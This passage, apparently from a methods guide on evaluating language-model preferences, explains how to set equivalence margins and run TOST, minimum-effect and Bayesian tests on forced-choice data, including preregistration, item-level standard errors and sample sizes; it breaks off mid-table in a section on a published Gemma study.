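An evaluator can use the budget to judge whether a study is worth running, but not to decide which effects matter. The earlier example with 100 items and five replies in each of eight cells had a standard error of 2.15 percentage points. If the true effect is zero, that study has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence only when the margin is at least 2.93 standard errors, or 6.3 points. The bank's margin of 1.25 points would require about 2,500 items for the same chance. An evaluator who can run only 100 should say in advance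 that the study tests for effects of 6.3 points or more. Lakens describes such a margin as answering a resource question. Other researchers can use it to see what a study of that size can rule out, but a bank with a 1.25-point margin would learn little from the study.

For most evaluations, researchers should base the margin on the consequences of an effect if a use is known, and on human judgement if not. The null contrasts show whether the method is precise enough for that margin, and the budget determines whether the study can reach a conclusion.

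### Percentage points or nats

A margin of 0.20 nats and a margin of 5 percentage points are nearly the same thing at even odds and very different elsewhere.

| Starting probability | Change from adding 0.20 nats | Nats needed to add 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 70% | +4.0 points | 0.25 |
| 80% | +3.0 points | 0.35 |
| 90% | +1.7 points | 0.75 |
| 95% | +0.9 points | no finite amount |

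The choice between a margin in percentage points and one in nats matters even when the average preference is close to 50%, because preferences on individual items may be far from 50%. Suppose a model favours the cautious portfolio by 3 nats on half the items and the bold one by 3 nats on the other half. Shifting every item 0.80 nats towards caution raises the average share of cautious picks only from 50% to 53.9%. That 3.9-point change is within a 5-point margin, but the 0.80-nat shift is four times a 0.20-nat margin.

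The mean content effect can also rise noticeably when the model's choices barely change. If an update to a model raises the probability of the cautious portfolio from 0.999 to 0.9999 on ten items out of 100 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean content effect rises by 0.23 nats. The share of cautious picks rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which no user would notice.

Percentage points suit sampled answers because a share of picks is always finite and is easy to understand for someone who has to act on it. Log-odds from counts need a correction when all the replies agree, and that correction can be larger than the margin. The drawback of percentage points is that a position lean shrinks the content effect in averaged probabilities. With a lean of 3 nats, a 5-point margin would count content effects of up to about 1 nat as equivalent, and a 1-nat effect would be a 73%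 preference without the lean. An evaluator who uses percentage points should therefore also set a limit on the position effect, above which they will not claim equivalence.

Nats suit token probabilities, which are precise enough to give finite log-odds and avoid that shrinkage. The evaluator should state the sampling temperature along with the margin, since halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between two tokens. If a few extreme items could dominate the mean, the evaluator can also report the change in percentage points, after choosing in advance which scale to base the decision on.

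### Half-effects and full gaps

A margin, like an effect, can be stated as the distance from the midpoint (a half-effect) or as the full difference (a full gap). At 0.20 nats, the model picks the cautious portfolio 55% of the time, which is 5 points above even odds and 10 points above the bold portfolio's 45%. A margin of "5 points" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says which of the two it limits.

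The same doubling can come from how a variable is coded in statistical software. Suppose an analyst models whether the reply was A, using a variable that shows which portfolio A stood for. If the variable is +1 for the cautious portfolio and −1 for the bold one, its coefficient is 0.20 nats. If the variable is 1 for cautious and 0 for bold, the coefficient is 0.40 nats, because it now measures the whole change from one portfolio to the other.

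Comparing full gaps with a margin set for half-effects can change the conclusion. Fitch reports half-effects throughout and applies the 0.15-nat margin to them. For two of the ten wordings, the 90% intervals for the order effect ran from −0.262 to −0.082 and from −0.293 to −0.091. Both include −0.15, so it is unclear whether these effects exceed the margin. Doubling the values to give full gaps produces intervals from −0.524 to −0.164 and from −0.586 to −0.182. If the margin stayed at 0.15, both effects would appear to exceed it.

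The safest remedy is to state the margin as a pair of probabilities as well as a number, for example, "A model at the margin picks the cautious portfolio 55% of the time and the bold one 45%." Readers can then tell whether the number is the distance from 50% or the difference between the two probabilities, which is twice as large.

### Why Cohen's *d* is a poor choice

Researchers in psychology often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. This lets them compare studies that used different scales. In a forced-choice evaluation, however, the standard deviation depends heavily on the evaluator's decisions.

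A model without position bias might pick the cautious portfolio 55% of the time on average, with true rates that vary between items by a standard deviation of 0.20. The effect, measured as the difference from 0.50, is always 0.05, but *d* varies.

| Standard deviation taken across | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 items, 8 replies each | 0.26 | 0.19 |
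| 100 items, 40 replies each | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Repeated runs of the same 100 items, 40 replies each | 0.007 | 6.9 |

More draws per item remove random variation from the denominator and raise *d*, even though the preference is the same. The last row is plausible, since *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of *d* above 30 from three runs and warns readers not to take them as a conventional effect size. Lowering the temperature also raises *d*. At temperature zero, replies to one prompt hardly vary, so a *d* based on that variation has a denominator close to zero.

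The choice of items also changes *d*. If content effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats among very similar questions and 2 nats among a mixed set, a margin of *d* = 0.2 means 0.10 nats for the similar questions and 0.40 nats for the mixed set. An evaluator could make equivalence easier to show by adding more varied items.

Even rewording the prompt can change the standard deviation of a model's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of models that score research proposals. One newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would have grown from 0.06 to 0.11 points on the scoring scale. Zhang and Yang call the standardised mean a fragile summary in this case and rely on other measures.

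Setting the margin in *d* also creates a statistical problem. Lakens points out that the margin has to be converted with the standard deviation observed in the study, which biases the test. The bias is usually small in a single study, and researchers who don't know how much their measure varies can still fall back on *d*. Evaluators of language models rarely need to, because percentage points and nats already have a fixed meaning.

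### Choosing the margin after the data

Suppose the 90% interval for the difference between the share of cautious picks and one half runs from −0.015 to 0.039. If the margin is 0.05, the whole interval falls inside it and the evaluator reports equivalence. If the margin is 0.03, the upper end falls outside it and the result is undecided. Either margin would have looked reasonable beforehand, so an evaluator who had already seen the interval could choose the one that gave the result they wanted.

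If the interval excludes zero, choosing the margin after seeing the data can produce any of the three verdicts. For an interval from 0.012 to 0.048, the effect is negligible at a margin of 0.05, undecided at 0.03, and meaningful at 0.01. In practice, a small change in the margin can be enough to change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports results at two margins, so readers can see that five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at 0.02 and all ten at 0.03.

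Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case of a researcher who always sets the margin just beyond the far end of the confidence interval. Every study then finds equivalence, whatever the true effect, so the test no longer limits false findings of equivalence to 5%. They conclude that the margin must be independent of the data. Writing the margin down before seeing the data is the simplest way to ensure this, but their examples from drug trials show that doing so is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

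A trial of inhaled insulin had no prespecified margin for showing that the drug was not appreciably worse than its comparator. The US regulator still accepted that it was not appreciably worse, because the interval for the difference in a blood-sugar measure ended at 0.3 and the standard margin for insulins was 0.4. The standard existed before the trial, so the results could not have influenced it. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin of 2 percentage points that the researchers had fixed in advance, but the regulator's advisers judged the margin too generous. The regulator refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

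Forced-choice evaluations of language models have no standard equivalence margins. An evaluator who forgot to set one before seeing the data can still report the confidence interval, but should not draw a conclusion about equivalence from it.

### What to preregister

A preregistration is a dated document that fixes the analysis before the data exist, filed where its author can't change it unnoticed. It needs to include more than the equivalence margin, because each of the other entries below can also change the conclusion.

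| To fix | Example for the portfolio study |
|---|---|
| Effect | Mean log-odds of choosing the cautious portfolio, averaged over cells and then over items |
| Sign | Positive means cautious |
| Scale | Nats from token probabilities at temperature 1, measured from even odds |
| Margin | 0.20 nats either way (55% against 45%), with the reason for it |
| Items | The 200 pairs in a named file, with a checksum |
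| Cells | All eight for every item |
| Exclusions | Drop an item from all cells if invalid replies have more than 0.01 of the probability in any cell |
| Decision rule | Negligible if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, meaningful if it lies wholly beyond, otherwise undecided |

The document should give the reason for the smallest effect size as well as the number. The archives behind *The Organization of Inference* (2026) record a margin of 0.10 in success probability but no justification based on costs or sample size, so nobody can now judge whether 0.10 was sensible.

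Researchers can do a trial run first, which is the best way to learn how much the items vary. They should keep its items out of the main study and should not use its estimate of the content effect to set the margin.

Longer projects can fix the analysis in stages. Zhang and Yang filed six such documents, one per stage, each covering the prompts, code and analysis scripts before any model produced output for that stage. They also logged 17 amendments, each written before they looked at the result it affected. They formalised one set of thresholds only after seeing data from the second stage. They call it a proposal and applied it unchanged to two later pairs of models, which is a reasonable remedy for setting it late.

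### Whether every margin is arbitrary

The usual objection is that nobody can prove that 0.20 nats is right and 0.15 wrong, so a verdict of equivalence only reflects the evaluator's opinion about what matters. Koobs and Koning (2026) accept much of this in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. In their view, researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, yet the test's error guarantee depends on it.

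Reporting the interval lets readers apply their own margins. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a difference in ratings with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229 and concludes that two systems are equivalent at a margin of 0.25 points. A reader who cares about differences of 0.20 can see that the interval extends past that margin, so the data don't settle whether the systems are equivalent by that standard. Evaluators can also report the verdict at a stricter and a looser margin, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does with margins of 3 and 7 percentage points alongside its chosen 5.

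Koobs and Koning propose replacing the fixed margin with the smallest margin that the data support, which for the interval from −0.015 to 0.039 is 0.039. Decision-makers can use that bound to calculate their own losses. If the bank's losses grow with the size of the leaning, it can calculate its loss at 3.9 points and be 95% confident that the true loss is no larger. If the report said only "equivalent at 0.05", the bank would have to use 5 points, which gives a looser bound on the loss. Koobs and Koning show that a yes-or-no verdict is sufficient only if the loss jumps at the margin and is otherwise flat, as when a regulation sets a pass mark.

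Critics of this proposal, including Campbell and Gustafson, reply that an equivalence test can never fail if its margin is taken from the same data. The analyst found 0.039 by looking for the smallest margin beyond which the data exclude every effect, and an exact repeat of the study would confirm that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that a statistical report should be judged by how useful it is for decisions, not by whether it could have failed a test.

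For an evaluator, the two sides mostly address different tasks. The bound is more useful to a bank, whose costs the evaluator may not know. But a developer who announces that a model has no meaningful preference is making a claim that should be able to fail a test, and that requires a margin fixed beforehand. A report can include both. In one of their tests, Zhang and Yang examined whether giving the old and new versions the same facts would change the gap between their scores. They report an exclusion bound of 0.143 standard deviations, meaning that the data rule out a change of that size or larger.

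Readers who bring their own margin, like evaluators, may be tempted to choose it after seeing the result. Someone who wants the model to be biased can see an upper limit of 0.039 and decide that the margin should always have been 0.03. A reader's margin is credible if it comes from costs or rules that existed before the study. Lakens asks authors to state the margin wherever they state the conclusion, including in the abstract, because "no meaningful preference" at 0.05 nats is a very different finding from "no meaningful preference" at 0.50 nats.

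## Testing whether the content effect is negligible, meaningful or undecided

The evaluator can call the content effect negligible if the data rule out every effect at least as large as the margin, and meaningful if they rule out every effect smaller than the margin. Otherwise, the result is undecided. An equivalence test can show that the effect is negligible and a minimum-effect test can show that it is meaningful, but the ordinary test against zero can show neither.

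### Three tests on the same average

All three tests use one number per item, the item's effect. In the portfolio study, the evaluator calculates it by averaging the share of cautious picks across the cells, giving each cell equal weight, and subtracting 0.50. The effects of the *n* items have mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, so the standard error of the mean is SE = *s*/√*n*. The true mean effect over all items of this kind is μ, and the margin is Δ.

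| Test | Null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject | Statistic | Rejects at the 5% level if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against zero | μ = 0 | *t* = *d*/SE | *t* is above *t*₀.₉₇₅ or below −*t*₀.₉₇₅ |
| Equivalence | μ ≤ −Δ or μ ≥ Δ | *t*_L = (*d* + Δ)/SE and *t*_U = (*d* − Δ)/SE | *t*_L is above *t*₀.₉₅ and *t*_U is below −*t*₀.₉₅ |
| Minimum effect | μ ≤ Δ | *t* = (*d* − Δ)/SE | *t* is above *t*₀.₉₅ |

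Here *t*₀.₉₅ is the value that a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. For 40 items it is 1.685, and *t*₀.₉₇₅ is 2.023.

The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Rearranging its two conditions gives *d* − *t*₀.₉₅ × SE > −Δ and *d* + *t*₀.₉₅ × SE < Δ. The left-hand sides are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. The effect is therefore negligible at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Similarly, the minimum-effect test rejects when the lower end of that interval lies above Δ. The 95% interval corresponds to the test against zero, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out.

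Both tests can be run at 5% without a correction because a claim of equivalence requires both to reject. If the true effect is at or above Δ, equivalence is wrongly claimed only when the upper test rejects by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well cannot make this mistake more common. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* notes that the probability of two events both happening is never larger than the probability of either.

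The minimum-effect test is more complicated if a strong preference for the bold portfolio would also count, because an effect inside the margin could then be mistaken for a large one in either direction. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) therefore uses the 95% interval for this test and the 90% interval for equivalence. Lakens uses the 90% interval for both. The difference matters little in a study precise enough to confirm equivalence, because the margin must then be wider than about 1.645 standard errors, and at that width the 90% rule has a total error rate of 5.0%. The stricter 95% rule is safer for small studies, and the evaluator should say beforehand which rule applies.

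### From drug trials to preferences

Equivalence testing developed in drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug delivers about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original. The standard method was once to accept two drugs as equivalent if a test found no significant difference and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that, under this method, a less precise study could pass where a more precise one with the same observed difference would fail.

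In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the old method, the drugs count as equivalent when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, because the difference is then significantly different from zero. The two one-sided tests, now usually called TOST, give the opposite results, because the 90% interval extends past the margin to 20.9 in the imprecise study but only to 13.6 in the precise one. The old method's rate of false equivalence could reach 9.6% in a study with 40 degrees of freedom and approached 20% in larger studies.

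Evaluators of language models argue similarly when they write that a study was large and found no significant preference. The confidence interval is a better basis for claiming that a preference is negligible, because it shows which effect sizes the data exclude.

### Four worked cases

In the table, the margin is 0.05 and the standard deviation between items is 0.10. A model at the margin picks the cautious portfolio 55% of the time. A *p*-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as far from it as the data observed. A test rejects the null hypothesis when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

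| Items | Mean effect | Standard error | 90% interval | *p* against zero | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.012 | 0.0158 | −0.015 to 0.039 | 0.45 | Negligible |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.0158 | 0.003 to 0.057 | 0.065 | Undecided |
| 40 | 0.090 | 0.0158 | 0.063 to 0.117 | below 0.001 | Meaningful |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.012 to 0.028 | below 0.001 | Negligible |

For the mean of 0.012, *t*_L is (0.012 + 0.05)/0.0158 = 3.92 and *t*_U is (0.012 − 0.05)/0.0158 = −2.40. Both exceed 1.685 in absolute value. The *p*-values are about 0.0002 and 0.011. Researchers usually report only the larger one, because the claim of equivalence fails if either test fails.

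A mean of 0.030 is also inside the margin, but the interval extends beyond it, to 0.057. The model may have no preference or one slightly too large to ignore, and 40 items are too few to tell which. Neither the test against zero nor the equivalence test rejects its null hypothesis. An evaluator who had run only the test against zero would probably have reported "no significant preference".

The mean of 0.090 passes the minimum-effect test with *t* = (0.090 − 0.05)/0.0158 = 2.53 and *p* = 0.008. Its 95% interval starts at 0.058, so it also passes under Isager and Fitzgerald's rule.

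With 400 items, a mean of 0.020 is four standard errors from zero and six from the margin. The model leans towards caution, but too little to matter by the standard set beforehand. Both findings belong in the report. "No effect" would be wrong here. Lakens advises against that phrase even when the test against zero isn't significant, because an equivalence test never rules out effects smaller than its margin.

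A result can also differ significantly from zero without being shown to be either negligible or meaningful. If the 40 items had averaged 0.035, the *p*-value against zero would have been 0.033 and the 90% interval would have run from 0.008 to 0.062. Isager and Fitzgerald warn against calling such an effect meaningful, because a significant result that fails the equivalence test doesn't show that the effect exceeds the margin. Null results can be undecided too. Zhang and Yang called one of theirs inconclusive because it ruled out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more.

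### Items are the unit, not answers

A study with 40 items, eight cells and 20 draws per cell collects 6,400 answers. If an analyst treats the answers as independent, the standard error is at most 0.5/√6,400 = 0.00625. The correct standard error from the worked cases is 0.0158, about 2.5 times as large.

The answers aren't independent because 160 of them come from each item. If an item makes the cautious portfolio look attractive, that will affect all 160 answers. Another 160 answers to the same item would add little information about what the model would do with a different item.

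Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same item. In this example the design effect is (0.0158/0.00625)² = 6.4, which takes a correlation of only 0.034. Answers can therefore look almost independent and still make the naive standard error badly wrong.

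The error changes the conclusion about the undecided mean of 0.030. With a standard error of 0.00625, its 90% interval runs from 0.020 to 0.040, so the analyst reports a negligible effect. If the true effect were exactly 0.05, the analyst would call it negligible 26% of the time instead of 5%. The analyst would also find a preference 44% of the time when testing against zero, even if the true effect were zero.

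In a passage of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that Didenko and colleagues quote, Miller's rule for language models is to calculate the standard error from the mean score of each question, not from all answers pooled together.

The smaller standard error estimates how much the mean would change if the evaluator ran the same 40 items again, but few readers want to know only that. *The Deterministic Horizon* shows how variation between reruns can be confused with variation between questions. It tests equivalence within 5 percentage points on three runs, and both one-sided tests give *p* below 0.05. But the paper acknowledges that the runs differ only through random variation on the server, so their agreement shows little about other questions. It suggests a stronger test on its 5,000 individual questions, which would need no new calls.

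Items can also be grouped. If the 40 portfolio questions came from five templates with eight sets of numbers each, the evaluator has only five independent pieces of evidence about questions written in other ways, so the evaluator should average within each template and test the five averages. Whether this is necessary depends on how the items were chosen and what the claim covers. If the claim covers only those five templates, the templates are fixed and the sets of numbers are the unit of analysis.

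### Calculating the interval

The simplest method is the one used so far, a *t* test on item averages. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives the same calculation for a different problem. It averages over random seeds within each of ten models, then tests the ten averages against −0.03 and +0.03 with nine degrees of freedom. An evaluator can use the same formulas with items in place of models and draws in place of seeds.

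The *bootstrap* uses resampling instead of the *t* distribution. It draws 40 items at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps every answer to each drawn item, and calculates the mean effect. It does this 10,000 times and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the means as the ends of the 90% interval. This is useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two effects. The resampling must draw whole items, because drawing single answers repeats the error described in the previous section.

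A *mixed logistic model* uses the individual answers without averaging them first. In the notation of the eight cells, it describes the log-odds of choosing X in item *i* as

M + *u*ᵢ + (O + *v*ᵢ)·*o* + L·*l* + C·*c*,

where *u*ᵢ is the item's own departure from the average content effect M, and *v*ᵢ lets the order effect vary between items. The model estimates how widely the *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are spread, and the standard error of M takes that spread into account. It can handle unequal numbers of answers and doesn't need half a reply added to each count. The margin has to be in nats, however, and M describes an item in the middle of the range, not the average share of picks. If content effects vary between items with a standard deviation of 2 nats, an M of 0.20 raises the average share by about 3 points, not 5.

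All of these methods become less reliable with few items. The *t* test assumes that the item effects are roughly normal, and one extreme item among ten can decide the result. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow even when the effects are normal, by about 4% with 40 items, 15% with ten and 31% with five. A mixed model fitted to a handful of items often estimates the spread between them as zero and then treats the answers as independent.

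Didenko and colleagues report that statisticians commonly set a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors adjusted for grouping, and that tests comparing panels of 11 to 20 models have error rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that sets of evaluation problems often come from only two to ten sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. That advice is probably too strict for item averages over 160 answers, which vary more smoothly than single right-or-wrong scores. For a small study with grouped questions, the same paper favours a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

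The methods also fail when the answers never vary. If a model picks the cautious portfolio in all 160 answers to all 40 items, the standard deviation between items is zero. The *t* statistic then divides by zero, every bootstrap sample has the same mean, and the estimate of M in the logistic model grows without limit. An exact bound still works. Because all 40 items gave the same result, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 93% of similar items would do so too. Even if the model always picked the bold portfolio on the other 7%, the mean effect would be at least 0.43, far beyond the margin.

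The same bound applies if every item has an effect of exactly zero. At most 7% of similar items could then have a nonzero effect, each no larger than 0.50, so the mean stays within 0.036 of zero. But a position-locked model also produces this pattern, so the evaluator should check which letters the model chose before calling the result negligible.

### How many items a study needs

If the true effect is zero, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence is approximately

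*n* = [(1.645 + 1.282) × *s*/Δ]².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time. The calculation uses 10% because the study can fail in two ways, with an interval that extends too far up or too far down, and the total chance of failure should be 20%.

With *s* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.05, this gives 34.3, so the study needs 35 items. With Δ = 0.025, it gives about 137. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. These figures use a normal approximation, and using the *t* distribution adds an item or two.

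*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses 0.8416 instead of 1.282 for the same purpose. That is the right value for a test that can fail in only one direction. In an equivalence test with a true difference of zero, it gives about 60% power, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% would take 39% more items than the formula gives.

The requirement is lowest when the true effect is exactly zero. The table shows how it grows when the model has a small real preference.

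| True effect | Items for an 80% chance of a "negligible" verdict, margin 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 41 |
| 0.02 | 69 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.04 | 619 |

If the true effect equals the margin of 0.05, no number of items is enough to show that it is negligible, because that verdict would be an error. The minimum-effect test has the same difficulty with effects just above the margin. Confirming that a true effect of 0.09 exceeds 0.05 takes 39 items, while showing that it differs from zero takes about ten. An evaluator who expects a small preference but chooses the number of items as if the true effect were zero will therefore often get an undecided result.

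The standard deviation usually comes from a trial run, and small trial runs estimate it poorly. If ten trial items have a standard deviation of 0.10, the true value could plausibly be between 0.07 and 0.18, so the number of items needed could be between 17 and 115.

When a study compares two models on the same items, it should use the standard deviation of the per-item differences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* calculates this from how often one model is right and the other wrong. If two models each score 80% and differ on 10% of the questions, a paired test needs about 2,140 questions for a margin of 2 points, while an unpaired test needs about 6,850. *Response drift across frontier large language models* correctly treats the question as the unit of analysis, with 62 values per model, but compares the models with an unpaired test. Pairing the values by question would probably have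 given narrower intervals.

### An average of zero made of strong preferences

Suppose the study has 100 items. The model picks the cautious portfolio 70% of the time on the 50 items about retirement savings, and the bold one 70% of the time on the 50 items about a small windfall. The effects are +0.20 and −0.20, so the mean is zero. The standard deviation is 0.201, and the 90% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.033, well inside a margin of 0.05.

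The verdict is correct about the average, but the model has a clear preference on every item, and the average depends on the mix of items the evaluator happened to write. With 75 retirement questions and 25 about windfalls, the mean would be 0.10 and the same model would get a verdict of meaningful caution.

If the evaluator can name the groups in advance, they can fix this by testing each group separately. A claim that the model has no meaningful preference then requires both groups to pass. In this example, both would fail by a wide margin.

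Without known groups, the evaluator can test how far the individual effects are from zero. The evaluator splits each item's answers into two halves, each with ten draws from every cell, and multiplies the two estimates of the effect. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average and the mean product estimates the mean squared effect. In the example the mean product is 0.04, and its square root is 0.20. Averaging the absolute values of the effects works less well, because noise gives even an item on which the model is indifferent an average absolute effect of about 0.03 after 160 answers.

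The margin for this test is the square of the original one, 0.05² = 0.0025. If the upper end of a bootstrap 90% interval for the mean product is below 0.0025, the typical effect is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. Ordinary amounts of data are enough for this test. For 100 items on which a model is truly indifferent, the upper end would be around 0.0005.

Claims about a single item require many more sampled answers. An 80% chance of confirming that one item's effect lies within 0.05 requires about 856 answers, or 107 in each of eight cells. An evaluator who needs such claims should use token probabilities if possible.

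### Showing that an effect is stable

A fully crossed design gives four estimates of the content effect, one from each pair of reversed cells. The evaluator can claim that the effect is meaningful in every layout only if all four estimates pass the minimum-effect test, and that it is negligible in every layout only if all four pass the equivalence test.

The figures below are for 40 items. Each estimate uses a quarter of the answers, so its standard error is 0.019 instead of 0.016.

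| Frame | Content effect | 90% interval | Exceeds 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with 1, then B with 2 | 0.11 | 0.078 to 0.142 | Yes |
| A with 2, then B with 1 | 0.10 | 0.068 to 0.132 | Yes |
| B with 1, then A with 2 | 0.09 | 0.058 to 0.122 | Yes |
| B with 2, then A with 1 | 0.06 | 0.028 to 0.092 | Undecided |

The average is 0.09, which exceeded the margin in the worked cases. The evaluator can claim a meaningful effect on average but not in every layout.

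Four tests at the 5% level need no correction here, for the same reason that TOST needs none. If the claim is false, the effect in at least one frame is at or below the margin. The evaluator could then make the claim only by mistakenly rejecting the null hypothesis in that frame, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. If one passing frame out of four were enough, each extra test would add another chance to pass by luck, and the evaluator would have to correct for it.

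Requiring all four frames to pass reduces power. If each frame has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass could be as low as 60%. Raising that to at least 80% means giving each frame a 95% chance, which takes about 26% more items.

Passing in every frame shows that the effect stays on the same side of the margin, but its size could still differ between frames. To show that the size is stable, the evaluator needs an equivalence test on the difference between each pair of frames. The largest gap in the table, between 0.11 and 0.06, has a 90% interval from 0.020 to 0.080. With a tolerance of 0.05, the data don't establish whether those two frames agree. Four frames give six such differences, and all six have to pass.

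The same procedure works for paraphrases, label sets or languages. It is much more demanding than the usual check, in which researchers call a result stable if they find no significant difference between versions. A small study will nearly always pass the usual check because it has little chance of detecting a difference.

### What a *p*-value of 0.573 leaves open

*Maya a1*, the study with 24 random orders of 12 options, tested whether a decision model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears. It shuffled the slots within each question 2,000 times to estimate how much accuracy would differ between slots by chance. For the model trained on shuffled options, about 57% of the shuffles gave differences at least as large as those observed (*p* = 0.573).

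Position can still affect this model's choices. Its flip rate was 10.7%, and when all 12 options had identical descriptions and differed only in position and name, the most favoured slot got 2.2 times the probability of the least favoured.

The results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The test measures average accuracy in each slot, where a change of order can help on one question and hurt on another, so the effects can cancel out, much as they did for the retirement and windfall questions. Identical options remove the differences in content that normally outweigh the bias toward a slot, so they reveal a bias too weak to affect most real questions.

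Even for average accuracy, the *p*-value of 0.573 is not very informative by itself. The best and worst slots differed by 1.4 percentage points after adjusting for question difficulty. With about 540 answers per slot, each slot's accuracy is uncertain by roughly 1.8 points either way. The study had set 5 points as its smallest practical effect before the retraining results were available, and no slot differed from the average by close to that much. An equivalence test on the same data would therefore probably have supported the more useful claim that no slot raises or lowers accuracy by 5 points. With a margin of 1 point, the result would have been undecided.

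Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner warn in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a non-significant result may only reflect a small or variable sample, or the wrong choice of test. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, from the documentation of pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing texts, reports an experiment in which models compared 190 pairs of writing samples in both orders. For GPT-4.1 with one prompt, the archived *p*-value for position bias is 0.442. The documentation now warns that the *p*-value calculations treated the two orders of a pair as independent, and that a large *p*-value isn't evidence that bias is absent.

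We can work out the counts behind that value from the published proportions. GPT-4.1 chose the same text in both orders for 178 pairs. In ten of the other 12 pairs it chose the second position both times, and in two it chose the first position both times. If position had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. The old test did not detect the bias because it treated the 178 consistent pairs as random noise, although each contributes one choice to each position.

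The bias is still small. The model chose the first position 47.9% of the time, which is 2.1 percentage points below half, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 3.6 points below. The interval excludes zero and lies within a margin of 5 points, as in the worked case with 400 items. An interval that accounted for the 190 pairs reusing the same 20 texts would probably be somewhat wider.

### Bayesian intervals and e-values

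A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. The evaluator then checks whether the interval containing the most plausible 90% or 95% of the posterior lies inside the margin, here called the *region of practical equivalence*. Lakens notes that with a flat prior and the same interval width, the verdict is the same as with TOST. Unlike TOST, however, the Bayesian analysis lets the evaluator state a probability for the claim itself. For the undecided mean of 0.030, a flat prior gives a 90% probability that the effect lies within 0.05 of zero. A prior can also add information when there are few items, but it may determine the verdict by itself. If the prior for the effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the undecided case becomes negligible, with a 90% interval from −0.002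 to 0.039, but that prior already put the probability of an effect inside the margin at almost 99%. The evaluator should therefore show the verdict under several reasonable priors. Lakens adds that no principle fixes the width of the interval, so anyone who uses it for yes-or-no claims should use simulation to estimate how often they would be wrong.

Koobs and Koning propose *e-values* for people who want to choose the margin after seeing the data. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 or more is rare enough to reject it at the 5% level. The analyst calculates an e-value for every possible margin and reports the whole curve. For the mean of 0.012 with 40 items, and treating the standard error as known, a likelihood ratio of the kind they recommend supports a margin of 0.043 at the 10% level, 0.048 at 5%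 and 0.058 at 1%. A reader may pick any of these afterwards, which would invalidate a set of ordinary intervals. Independent studies can be combined by multiplying their e-values at each margin. However, the margin supported at 5% is wider than the 0.039 from an ordinary interval with the level fixed in advance. The method also limits the ratio of the error rate to the chosen level only on average over all the levels a reader might choose, so the error rate among the occasions on which someone chose 5% may exceed 5%. TOST is simpler and more powerful for a developer's claim that has to pass or fail at a known margin, while the curve suits a published result that many readers will use for different purposes.

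## Published studies that set a margin and tested against it

Equivalence tests are common in psychology but rare in evaluations of language models, and even fewer evaluations combine them with counterbalancing. The closest published example is Fitch's September 2026 study of Gemma 4-e4b, an open model from Google. The study crosses the arbitrary features of the prompt and tests position bias, a nuisance effect, against a margin of 0.15 nats. It does not test the preference that the design isolates against a margin.

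### The four cells of the Gemma study

Each prompt contains two short documents, an official guideline and a newer team update, that recommend different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" (two ways of running a project). The model must answer with one of the two words, and Fitch measures the log-odds between them.

The design varies which document comes first and which word each document recommends. This is the four-cell crossing of order and label described earlier, with the answer word in place of the label. The log-odds below are invented.

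| Cell | First document | Second document | Log-odds of "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.25 |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.75 |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.15 |
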